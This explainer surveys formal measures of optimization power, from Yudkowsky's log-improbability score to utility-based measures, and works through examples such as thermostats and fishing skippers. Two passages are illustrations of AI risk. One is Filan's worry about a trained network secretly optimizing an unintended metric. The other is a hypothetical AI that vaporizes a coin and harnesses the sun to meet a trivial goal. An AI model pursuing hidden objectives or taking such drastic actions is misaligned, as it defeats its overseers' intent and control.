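# Formal definitions and measures of optimization power

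## What a definition of optimization has to settle

In ordinary speech, optimization means making something as good as possible by some standard. In the narrower sense used in computer science, an optimization algorithm takes a set of allowed solutions and an objective function that scores them, and returns the best-scoring solution or one close to it. Neither meaning quite covers what people want to call optimization. An engineer who gets more nails per dollar out of a factory is optimizing, and many would say the same of the evolution of the eye, though nobody specified an objective function for it.

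Researchers who study the theory of agents, many of them because they worry about advanced AI, have looked for a definition that takes in all of these cases, and for a number to go with it. They have not agreed on either. According to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, a reference page from a research group in that field, there is no accepted formal definition, and people mostly feel that they know optimization when they see it. The trouble starts with quite ordinary systems:

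- A chess program picks moves that lead to a won position, against an opponent who is trying to prevent it.
- A thermostat switches a heater on and off and so keeps a room near one temperature.
- A plant grows towards its full size, and goes on growing after someone cuts off a branch.
- Natural selection fills a population with heritable traits that help their carriers to reproduce.
- Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes a set of numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces an error.
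- A ball on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom.
- A bottle cap keeps the water in the bottle.

All seven bring about a narrow result where many others were possible, but few people would say that all seven optimize. Most would say that the chess program does and the bottle cap doesn't, and people tend to disagree about the ball. The bottle cap example first appeared in the literature in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan used it to show that a natural-sounding definition counts the cap as an optimizer. Under that definition, a system optimizes any quantity that ends up much higher than it would have been without the system.

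### Whether, and how strongly

Whether a system optimizes at all is a separate question from how strongly it does so. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several proposed measures, uses length as an analogy. Every object has a length that can be measured with a ruler, but nobody would define an object as "a thing that has length". Similarly, one could have a good measure of optimization and still lack a definition of it.

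Some proposals deliberately blur the line. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that moves from a broad set of starting states to a small target set despite disturbances. The ball in the valley meets this definition. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but a capable robot could lift it over. Because the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance, Flint calls them a stronger case of the same thing, which makes optimization a matter of degree. Dovetail also accepts the ball as an optimizer, though a boring one, and suggests that the interesting cases are agents.

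Strength may not be a single quantity either. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists how far a system climbs its ranking and how long it takes. For systems with more structure, it adds robustness, the ease of giving the system a new target, and expected utility. The term "optimization power" also has more than one meaning. Dovetail uses it for a rate, optimization per unit of time. The older sense, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), doesn't depend on time. It is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability, without the optimizer, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

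### Four choices

To apply a definition or measure of optimization to an actual system, one first has to specify which outcomes were possible, which of them count as better, what would have happened without the optimizer, and what separates the optimizer from its environment.

The outcome space is the set of states the system could end in, as described by the person measuring. For gradient descent, these could be the possible values of the numbers being adjusted or the possible arrangements of atoms in the computer. *The ground of optimization* requires the atoms, because the numbers alone are an inert part of the system, changed by something outside the description. The level of detail can also change the calculated probability. Three fair coins can land in eight equally likely sequences, so the chance of all heads is one in eight. Recording only the number of heads groups these sequences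 into four outcomes. Grouping detailed states into larger classes like this is called coarse-graining. Someone who wrongly treats the four outcomes as equally likely will put the chance of all heads at one in four. This mistake is easy to spot with coins but harder to spot with a plant, because there is no obvious list of the ways a plant could grow.

A definition also has to specify a target or, more generally, a ranking of outcomes. Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), imagines space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries rock samples back to Earth. In the crater, lower is always better, while for the rocket almost every state is equally bad except the few in which the samples are safely home. Altair avoids the word "preference" for such rankings because a crater has no mind. One obvious way to cheat is to wait for the outcome and then declare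 that it was the target. Dovetail does not think this makes a definition impossible, but expects a good one to make clear why the trick fails.

The baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes if the optimizer were absent, idle or acting at random. Altair considers several baselines for the rocket. One spreads the probability evenly over all the space that contains both planets. Another assumes that the fuel burns and releases its energy, and gives equal weight to every result that uses that much energy. A third includes only orbits with the right energy that pass through the launch site. Each added assumption makes the landing less surprising, so the same flight counts as less optimization. Flint's definition uses no probabilities, but it compares a small target set with a larger set of starting states, which partly serves the purpose of a baseline.

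The last choice is where to draw the boundary between the optimizer and the world. This is easy for a robot that moves a vase, but hard for a tree, which has no separate part that makes the rest grow. Filan's liver is another hard case. It greatly increases his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without it, but it still seems wrong to call it an optimizer of bank balances. Flint says that asking which part of a system is the optimizer has no answer, just as there is no answer to "which one is doing the orbiting, the planet or the star?" Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* likewise allows for an optimizing system that contains no optimizer.

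These choices depend on each other. Working out what would have happened without the optimizer requires knowing what to remove. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport. The baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. But you actually believe that your friend wants to reach the airport, so to get the baseline you have to set aside that one belief and keep all the others. You can only do this if you have already identified the agent, so a measure of this kind can test a suspected optimizer but can't be used to find one.

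### Rankings and utilities

A preference ordering only ranks outcomes from worse to better. It must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other (ties are allowed). It must also be transitive, meaning that if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. From the ranking alone, we cannot tell whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can number the places in any way that preserves this order, but averages of such numbers mean nothing. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the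 four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

A utility function adds distances to a ranking of outcomes, and we can find those distances from preferences over lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has to be 3/4, the average value of the lottery. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4. Both sets of numbers describe the traveller's preferences equally well. Each number in the second set is 4 times the corresponding number in the first, plus 1. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant would also preserve the preferences.

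So most of what one might read off a utility function depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Cardiff is worth 1.33 times Bangkok on one scale and 1.25 times on the other, and the gap between them is 1/4 on one and 1 on the other. The ratio of two gaps stays the same. On both scales, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Temperature works the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that only ratios of utility differences are real, and that a measure of optimization is very questionable if it changes when someone doubles all the utilities or adds ten to each.

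### Probabilities, bits and entropy

A probability distribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For example, a room with no control over its heating might be cold, mild, warm or hot, each with probability 1/4.

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you have to double 1 to reach it, so log₂ 8 = 3. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. An event with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, one with probability 1/8 carries 3, and each further bit halves the probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the bits of independent events add. If these two events are independent, both happen with probability 1/32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

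Entropy is the average number of bits over a whole distribution:

H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

The entropy for the uncontrolled room is 2 bits. With a mediocre thermostat, the room might be mild half the time, warm a quarter of the time, cold an eighth and hot an eighth, which gives an entropy of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. With a perfect thermostat, the room is always mild, so the entropy is zero.

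KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution q departs from another distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log₂(q(x)/p(x))

When p is the distribution for the uncontrolled room, the divergence from p is 0.25 bits for the mediocre thermostat and 2 bits for the perfect one. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them makes the divergence infinite for the perfect thermostat, because the uncontrolled room is sometimes cold, which has probability zero under the perfect thermostat.

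Now suppose the heater jams at full power and the room is always hot. The entropy is again zero and the divergence from the uncontrolled room is again 2 bits, as with the perfect thermostat. Neither quantity depends on how outcomes are ranked, so neither can distinguish a comfortable room from an unbearable one. *Optimisation Measures* makes use of this by taking KL divergence as a goal-neutral measure of "disturbance", or how much an action changes the world, whether for better or worse.

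Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by learning the value of another. It equals the entropy of the first variable minus the average entropy that remains once you know the second.

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time, and a thermostat's sensor detects which. A perfect sensor provides 1 bit of information, which removes all uncertainty about the room's state. If the sensor is wrong one time in four, whichever state the room is in, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain after a reading, so the sensor provides about 0.19 bits. A sensor stuck on "cold" provides no information, even though it is right half the time.

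### The hope of another Shannon

One practical reason to want a definition of optimization is to be able to tell from a program's code, before anyone runs it, whether it will optimize for something unintended. Filan worries about a programmer who trains a neural network to earn high reward and does not notice that the finished network itself optimizes for some other metric, which only happened to track the reward during training. In a later review of his essay, Filan wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed a definition that would allow such a check.

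The other reason is the precedent of information, which was also a vague word until Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made it a quantity. He set aside what messages mean, because an engineer's system has to work for any message that someone might select from the possible ones. Instead, he counted the possibilities and took the logarithm. A teletype with 32 symbols of equal length sends 5 bits per symbol, whatever the telegram is about, and the same unit works for speech and television. He also proved that entropy is, up to the choice of unit, the only measure of uncertainty that meets three modest requirements, one of which is that splitting a choice into two stages should not change the total.

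*Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimization could likewise be measured in bits, on one scale that applies across many different contexts. The example of the jammed heater gives a reason for doubt. Shannon could leave meaning out of his theory of communication, but a measure of optimization that leaves out the ranking of outcomes can't distinguish the thermostat from the fault. The measure therefore has to include the ranking, which has proved hard to combine with the probabilities. *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel, follows Shannon's method by stating six formal requirements for a measure based on utility, and proves that any measure that satisfies all six is just expected utility on a suitably chosen scale.

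Shannon put little weight on his uniqueness proof. He thought the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. For example, entropy determines how many bits per symbol one needs to encode a long message. A measure of optimization would need similar results. It would also help to know how amounts of optimization combine when one act of optimization follows another. Shannon's amounts of information add up for independent events, but *Optimisation Measures* leaves the corresponding rule for optimization as an open problem.

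## Optimization power as the improbability of an outcome

Calculating Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power takes four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Take the outcome that occurred, together with every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher.
3. Add up the baseline probabilities of all these outcomes.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of one over that sum.

As a formula, with P for the baseline probability:

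OP(x) = log₂ ( 1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x) )

The simplest version, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts outcomes, which treats them all as equally likely. Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) replaces the count with a probability distribution over what would happen next without the optimizer. A later section covers the separate problem of constructing that distribution.

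If there are eight equally likely outcomes and you get the second best, two of the eight are at least that good. Their total probability is 2/8, so the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes this example from a wiki, which describes the result as one that would take a million random tries to match. Each further bit doubles the number of tries. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A trillion tries is only about 40 bits, although a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near a play as good as Shakespeare's.

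The words "at least as good" matter. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so if we scored exact sequences, every one of them would get 30 bits. If we rank the sequences by their number of heads, all heads still gets 30 bits, but a sequence with 15 heads gets only 0.8, because more than half of all sequences have at least that many. (This assumes that we chose the ranking before we saw the tosses.)

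### From an outcome to an action

An action can lead to several outcomes, and we may not want to give it credit for luck. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore scores an action by its average. For each outcome that the action may produce, multiply the outcome's bits by its probability given the action, then add up the results:

OP(a) = Σ p(x|a) · OP(x)

In the example with eight outcomes, an action with even odds of producing the best or the worst outcome scores (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 bits. An action certain to produce the third-best outcome scores log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits, so the gamble scores slightly higher.

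A ranking alone can't settle that comparison. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that comparing agents with mixed results requires attaching numbers to the outcomes, and that bits can supply them. But those numbers depend on the baseline probabilities. Suppose there are four outcomes. Agent A gets the best or the third best with even odds, while agent B gets the second best nine times in ten and otherwise the worst. If the baseline makes all four equally likely, A averages 1.2 bits and B averages 0.9. If the baseline gives the third-best outcome a probability of 5/8 and each of the others 1/8, A averages 1.6 bits and B averages 1.8. B is now the stronger optimizer, although neither the ranking nor the agents' behaviour has changed. Averaging bits in this way treats them as rewards, and the essay doubts that a purely ordinal notion of optimization has much use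 if measuring it requires this step.

The expected score can also differ from the scores observed. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a machine that leaves an eight-state puzzle in the second-best state twice and the best state once. It scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2⅓. But these runs may be unrepresentative, and if the machine reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, its expected score is close to 3 bits. The commenter suggests calling the bits of an actual result "optimization pressure exerted" and the expected bits "optimization power".

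### What chance alone scores

One might expect a system that does nothing to score zero. It usually scores more than that.

If outcomes vary continuously, with no ties, an outcome drawn at random from the baseline scores 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, on average. A draw scores at least 1 bit if it lands in the top half of the ranking and at least 2 bits if it lands in the top quarter, so the probability of scoring at least k bits is 2⁻ᵏ. Because the score can't be negative, its average is the integral of this probability from k = 0 to infinity, which is 1/ln 2.

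Now draw N outcomes and keep the best. A standard trick gives the average. Measured in units of 1.44 bits, the score of each draw follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same distribution that engineers often use for the lifetime of a component. The best of N scores then corresponds to the longest-lived of N light bulbs. With all N bulbs burning, the first failure comes after an average time of 1/N. The next takes another 1/(N−1), and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average time of 1. The total is the Nth harmonic number, so

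average score of the best of N = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln 2

The best of N random draws scores 4.2 bits on average for N = 10 and 10.8 bits for N = 1000. For large N, the average is very close to log₂ N + 0.83, so doubling the number of draws adds about one bit. Drawing a thousand options at random and picking out the best scores about as high as any thousand-try search can without knowing where to look. The score does not account for the resources those tries use, which a different family of measures covers.

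The zero point is awkward because zero bits marks the worst possible outcome rather than the result of doing nothing. Scores are therefore never negative. A system that sabotages its own goal and ends up in the worst tenth of outcomes still gets a positive score of up to 0.15 bits, while an idle system averages 1.44 bits.

Subtracting 1.44 from every score would fix this for continuous outcomes but not in general. The average score by chance is half a bit with two equally likely outcomes and about 1.09 bits with eight. If the only outcomes are success, with a probability of one in a million, and failure, the average is 0.00002 bits. The correction needed therefore depends on how finely someone has divided up the outcomes.

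Altair prefers to score changes, subtracting the bits of the starting state from the bits of the final state. A system that climbs from the middle of the ranking to the top sixteenth gains 3 bits, and loses them if it returns to the middle. Changes due to chance then average zero bits, if the starting state is also a random draw from the baseline. This works well for something like a probe rolling into a crater, but it is less useful for a rocket that has to bring samples home, because a rocket waiting on the launch pad ranks no higher than one that has exploded.

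### Adding up over tasks

If two tasks are independent under the baseline, their scores add, as bits do for any independent events. Statisticians combine evidence from independent studies in the same way. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* (Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan, 2022) converts a one-in-twenty result into 4.3 bits and counts two such results from independent studies as 8.6 bits.

The bits of separate tasks add up, but the sum generally isn't the score of the tasks treated as one. The 8.6 bits correspond to a probability of 1/400, which is the chance of getting a one-in-twenty result or better on each task. But scoring the combined task requires a complete ranking of the pairs of results, so we have to decide whether two one-in-twenty results are better or worse than a one-in-ten result and a one-in-forty result. If we rank pairs by their total bits, these two pairs tie, as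 do many others. Chance then produces a pair at least this good about once in 57 attempts, which gives the combined task a score of only 5.8 bits.

Additivity also magnifies the problem that acting at random scores above zero. Over a thousand independent tasks with continuous outcomes, a system that acts at random will score about 1,443 bits.

The measure gives a more puzzling result when a chess program plays many games. Suppose random moves would beat an opponent once in a thousand games. A program then scores about 10 bits for winning one game and about 1,000 for winning a hundred. Its code is the same throughout, so it seems odd to say that playing more made it a hundred times more powerful. The commenter with the puzzle machine raises the same difficulty, and adds that the result seems less odd for a person, whose chess games are all parts of one life. But running a copy of someone's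 brain through the same world a hundred times would not make that person a hundred times as powerful.

One remedy is to divide by the number of games. The resulting rate is probably what most people mean when they call a chess program strong. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests another view, in which the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, optimized once, whereas Deep Blue itself had to optimize every game separately.

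These two views correspond to different baselines. If the baseline replaces the program's moves with random moves, the games are independent and each win adds more bits. If it replaces the whole program with a randomly chosen one, the games are no longer independent, because a program good enough to win the first game will probably win the second. If one random program in a million would win every game, even an endless run of wins can't score more than about 19.9 bits. Specifying whether we are measuring the moves or the program's design resolves the puzzle.

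### Whether a high score is evidence of an optimizer

According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so highly optimized events are strong evidence for the optimization processes that produce them. A commenter objects that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Yudkowsky's measure is the logarithm of such a probability, where the hypothesis is that there is no optimizer. Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence instead uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the actual result under each competing hypothesis.

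In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, and we then observe a result of 10 bits. This rules out an optimizer, even though the result looks like good evidence for one because chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

Suppose we suspect that someone drew 1,000 options and kept the best, and the alternative is a single random draw. For the best of 1,000 to land at a given point in the ranking, one draw has to land there and the other 999 have to do worse. If t is the baseline probability of doing at least this well, the likelihood ratio for selection over chance is 1000·(1 − t)⁹⁹⁹. A one-in-a-thousand result favours selection by about 370 to 1. A one-in-a-hundred result scores 6.6 bits, well above the average for chance, but it counts against selection by about 23 to 1 because the best of 1,000 options should be better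 than that.

The commenter concedes that the original claim works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. If outcomes are continuous and a possible optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, a 10-bit result favours an optimizer by about 15 to 1, and a 20-bit result by about 15,000 to 1. Each extra bit doubles the ratio, consistent with Yudkowsky's claim. A result below about 6 bits is evidence against an optimizer. The claim is therefore roughly right for someone who has little idea how strong the optimizer might be, but it depends on that assumption, and even a large ratio has to be weighed against how plausible an optimizer was beforehand.

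An outcome can be strong evidence against chance without being evidence for an optimizer. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend using the same formula to convert p-values into bits, which they call S-values. They insist that these bits count only as evidence against the tested hypothesis, together with all the assumptions used to calculate the probability, and never as support for a rival hypothesis. Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits if the baseline is a fair coin, but they may only show that the coin has two heads. *Measuring Optimization Power* accepts this for its own examples, noting that if a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to land that way.

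Rafi and Greenland also advise testing rival hypotheses in the same way. For a study of antidepressant prescriptions in pregnancy and later autism diagnoses, they calculated 4.3 bits against the hypothesis of no association, but only 1.4 bits against a doubled diagnosis rate after a prescription. The study had reported no association, though its data were more compatible with a doubling. For a suspected optimizer, the equivalent would be to calculate how surprising the result is if the optimizer exists, as well as if it doesn't. That requires a model of what the optimizer would do, which the score alone doesn't provide.

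### Easy goals and difficult ones

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first would score far more bits. The commenter objects that the measure depends only on which state of the world came about and where it ranks, not on how it came about. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same achievement can require very different abilities.

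Altair had replied earlier in the same discussion that the number is supposed to measure how surprised you would be to find the world this far up the ranking if you believed there was no optimizer. On this reading, it does not measure effort. Someone who knew nothing about the buttons would be right to be astonished if they woke up in the best possible world, but would not be astonished to find a taco.

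How much the reply helps depends on the baseline. If the baseline spreads probability over every possible arrangement of the world, the best one is extremely improbable and the gap between the two buttons' scores is enormous. If it includes the buttons, and a random press is equally likely to hit either one, the best world has a baseline probability of one half, so pressing its button scores 1 bit and pressing the other scores 0. The second baseline seems closer to what we want for judging the person pressing. It also handles tacos sensibly, since without an optimizer a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert, so getting one there scores more. The commenter anticipates this answer but objects that working out how likely a taco is in each place already requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is much of what we were supposed to learn from the measure.

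Even with a good baseline, the task limits how high an optimizer can score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin and build a structure around the sun to power an endless search for signs that it had been tricked. It would still score only about 1 bit, because an ordinary toss would have satisfied the goal half the time.

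Another commenter there compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either string. In the other, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but most people would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for a searcher who can only try strings at random and learn whether each has passed. It looks easy to us because we see the short program immediately and don't notice the mental work of finding it. On this view, how impressive a solution seems to people is a more complicated notion that would have to be built on top of optimization power.

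Abilities that have little to do with intelligence can also raise the score. Another comment gives the example of a village idiot who learns the password to a huge, abandoned bank account. He can then bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, so he gains a great deal of optimization power without becoming any cleverer. Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and which also requires doing well in many different settings without using too many resources.

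## Measures that count how much better the outcome is

Optimization power depends on how rare a result is, but a rare result may be hardly better than a common one. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he sees no reason to fear such an AI.

Commenters replied that how much there is to gain is a fact about the problem, and that the measure is right to ignore it. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization gets you 0.99, and another hundred bits can't add more than 0.01.

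That seems right, but a ranking can't express "only a tiny bit better." Another commenter compares an investor who wants to maximize dollars with one who wants to maximize the logarithm of dollars. Both rank all final sums in the same order, so any result scores the same number of bits for both. But they choose differently between $1,000 for certain and even odds of $1 or $10,000. The gamble averages about $5,000, so the first investor takes it. Its average base-10 logarithm is 2, against 3 for the certain $1,000, so the second investor refuses. To say how much better one result is than another, we need a utility function.

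### Three attempts and how they fail

A small example, with numbers from MacDermott and Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and its sequel, helps in comparing the proposals. A fishing boat can come home with nothing, a good catch or a great catch, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The baseline makes these outcomes equally likely, for an expected utility of about 2.33. A careful skipper always brings home the good catch, for an expected utility of 3. A reckless skipper brings home nothing or the great catch with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2. The careful skipper therefore improves on the baseline, while the reckless one does worse.

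Optimization power ranks the two skippers in the opposite order. The baseline probability of a good catch or better is 2/3, so the careful skipper scores log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. The reckless skipper scores 0 half the time and log₂ 3 the other half, for an average of 0.79 bits.

Altair proposed an alternative in 2012, based on how fast expected utility changes. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant amount of optimization to make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimizers can use their gains to improve themselves. Dividing the rate of change by the current expected utility gives exponential growth, but it gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative, so he tentatively divided by the absolute value instead.

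The result depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If expected utility rises from 10 to 12, that is a gain of 20%. If we add 90 to every utility, which changes no preference, the same improvement is a gain of 2%. If we instead subtract 10, the starting utility is zero and the percentage is undefined. Altair suggested that zero might not be arbitrary, since an optimizer with no resources can't do anything and we could give that state a utility of zero. This would need a richer theory of utility than the standard one, in which only ratios of differences are meaningful.

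MacDermott and Oldenziel tried to avoid the problem by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. They ask what share of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

share(x) = Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(worst)), summed over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all outcomes

The score is log₂(1/share). Moving the zero or changing the scale now makes no difference. For the boat, the great catch makes up 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The good catch scores 0, because it and the great catch together make up the whole total. The second-worst outcome always scores 0 for the same reason. So the careful skipper gets 0 and the reckless one gets 0.40, which is still the wrong order.

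The score can also change because of an outcome that can't happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, a shipwreck with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability under the baseline and with either skipper. The good catch now scores 0.58 bits and the great catch 1.58. As the shipwreck gets worse, the score rises towards ordinary optimization power, although MacDermott and Oldenziel write that an impossible disaster can make the score arbitrarily low. Either effect would be a defect, and if the shipwreck is terrible enough, the sizes of the utilities no longer affect the score.

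John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) also measures optimization in bits, but it gets them from the length of a description. An efficient code uses log₂(1/q) bits to describe a state with probability q, so likely states get short descriptions. Wentworth picks a code that gives short descriptions to the states we want. Optimizing then means changing the world so that its description in this code gets shorter. For example, if the code assigns a high probability to a finished house, turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description.

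Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes provides such a code. In base 2, set

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

For the boat, the three probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, so the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The careful skipper's result always takes 1.64 bits to describe, and the reckless skipper's takes 2.64 bits on average. This one-bit difference equals the difference in expected utility.

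The average length is also the sum of the outcome's entropy and its KL divergence from q. Both skippers have a divergence of 1.64 bits, so the reckless skipper's extra bit is all entropy, which means the result is less predictable.

This is an elegant way to restate expected utility, but it doesn't give a fixed unit. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the gap between the skippers becomes two bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this criticism, and Wentworth notes that every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each positive scale factor. The same free parameter appears in earlier work on rationality. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) derived from a few requirements that rewards must equal negative information content. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) included an explicit conversion factor between utility and information.

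In the comments, Wentworth still defended compression as a way to tell large changes from small ones. A commenter had described a world of 2¹⁰⁰ states in which someone dislikes a quarter of them and is equally happy with the rest. Satisfying this person only shrinks the description from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth thought this was right, because such a person is easy to please. But the 0.42 bits saved are just log₂(4/3), the optimization power of landing in an acceptable state. They don't depend on the scale of the utilities, because the calculation only counts acceptable states.

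### Six conditions

After these failures, MacDermott and Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted. Their measure takes a baseline distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and a utility function. It should satisfy six conditions:

1. Small changes in any of the three inputs make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
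3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score the same.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If you choose between two actions at random, your score is the corresponding average of their scores.

They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not just be expected utility again.

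Their Proposition 1 shows that a measure satisfies all six formal conditions if and only if it is the expected value of the original utility function, rescaled and shifted so that the baseline averages zero. The scale can depend on the baseline and the preferences, but it must vary continuously with both.

The proof is short. Any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of certainties, so by condition 6 its score is the average of the scores of sure outcomes. These scores are numbers attached to outcomes, just as utilities are. By condition 5, their averages put lotteries in the same order as expected utility does (continuity takes care of ties). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about utilities then says that the two sets of numbers can differ only by a positive scale factor a and an added constant. Condition 4 fixes the constant, which leaves

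score = a · (expected utility after the action − expected utility at the baseline)

Under conditions 2 and 3, *a* depends on the scale of the utilities, so doubling the utilities halves *a*. Conversely, any measure of this form satisfies the conditions if *a* varies continuously.

We could set a to one over the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The careful skipper then scores 0.17 and the reckless one −0.08. These scores put the skippers in the right order, but they add nothing to what we already knew from the utilities.

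The proposition leaves the choice of a open, and a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested two candidates. One measures an action's gain over the baseline in standard deviations of the baseline's utility, which gives the careful skipper 0.39 and the reckless one −0.20. It is undefined when the baseline's outcome is certain. The other divides the gain by the gap between the baseline and the best outcome, so that a perfect result scores 1. The skippers get 0.4 and −0.2. But adding an impossible treasure with a utility of 1,000 lowers the careful skipper's score to below 0.001, the same problem that the shipwreck caused at the low end of the scale.

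One commenter questioned the conditions, pointing out that getting away with an armed robbery may pay less than a menial job and asking why the robbery should therefore take less optimization. The reply was that we may only want to credit useful optimization, and that skill at robbery isn't very impressive if you neither enjoy it nor make much money from it. Condition 5 assumes this answer, so it doesn't belong in a measure of difficulty.

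### The smallest change that does as well

Garrabrant's proposal keeps the first five conditions and drops the sixth. It measures disturbance by the KL divergence from the baseline. The score is the smallest disturbance among all distributions with at least as much expected utility as the action achieved, so any further disturbance the action causes doesn't count.

Suppose a boat comes home with a catch or with nothing, at even odds, and a skipper raises the chance of a catch to 3/4. With only two outcomes, the smallest change that does as well is the one the skipper actually made, so the score is

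½·log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½·log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = −0.29 + 0.50 = 0.21 bits

If the skipper tosses a coin each morning and doesn't intervene on heads, the chance of a catch is 5/8. Condition 6 would require half the previous score, or about 0.10 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 0.05. So the score applies to the whole distribution and isn't an average of scores for particular results. This is like having entropy without the information content of single events.

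With three outcomes, a skipper can disturb the baseline more than the expected utility requires. The careful skipper always brings home the good catch, so two outcomes that the baseline allowed are gone, which this measure counts as an infinite disturbance. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for nothing, a good catch and a great catch also have an expected utility of 3, and reaching them takes only 0.14 bits, which is the careful skipper's score.

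When expected utility falls, the measure is the negative of the smallest change that would restore it to the baseline. The reckless skipper scores −0.02 bits. This formula treats the loss as accidental. MacDermott and Oldenziel suggest a different one for someone trying to make things worse.

A skipper who is certain to bring home the best possible catch scores infinitely many bits, even if chance alone would have produced that catch half the time. Putting the new distribution first in the KL divergence would fix this problem. The skipper would then score 1 bit, the same as the optimization power.

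Reversing the order also connects the proposal to an older theory. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) models a decision-maker who starts with a probability distribution over choices and is penalized for every bit of departure from it. The decision-maker reaches a given expected utility with the smallest departure by multiplying each starting probability by e^(αu), where u is the choice's utility, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The number α sets the trade-off between bits and utility, so doubling the utilities requires halving α to keep the same distribution.

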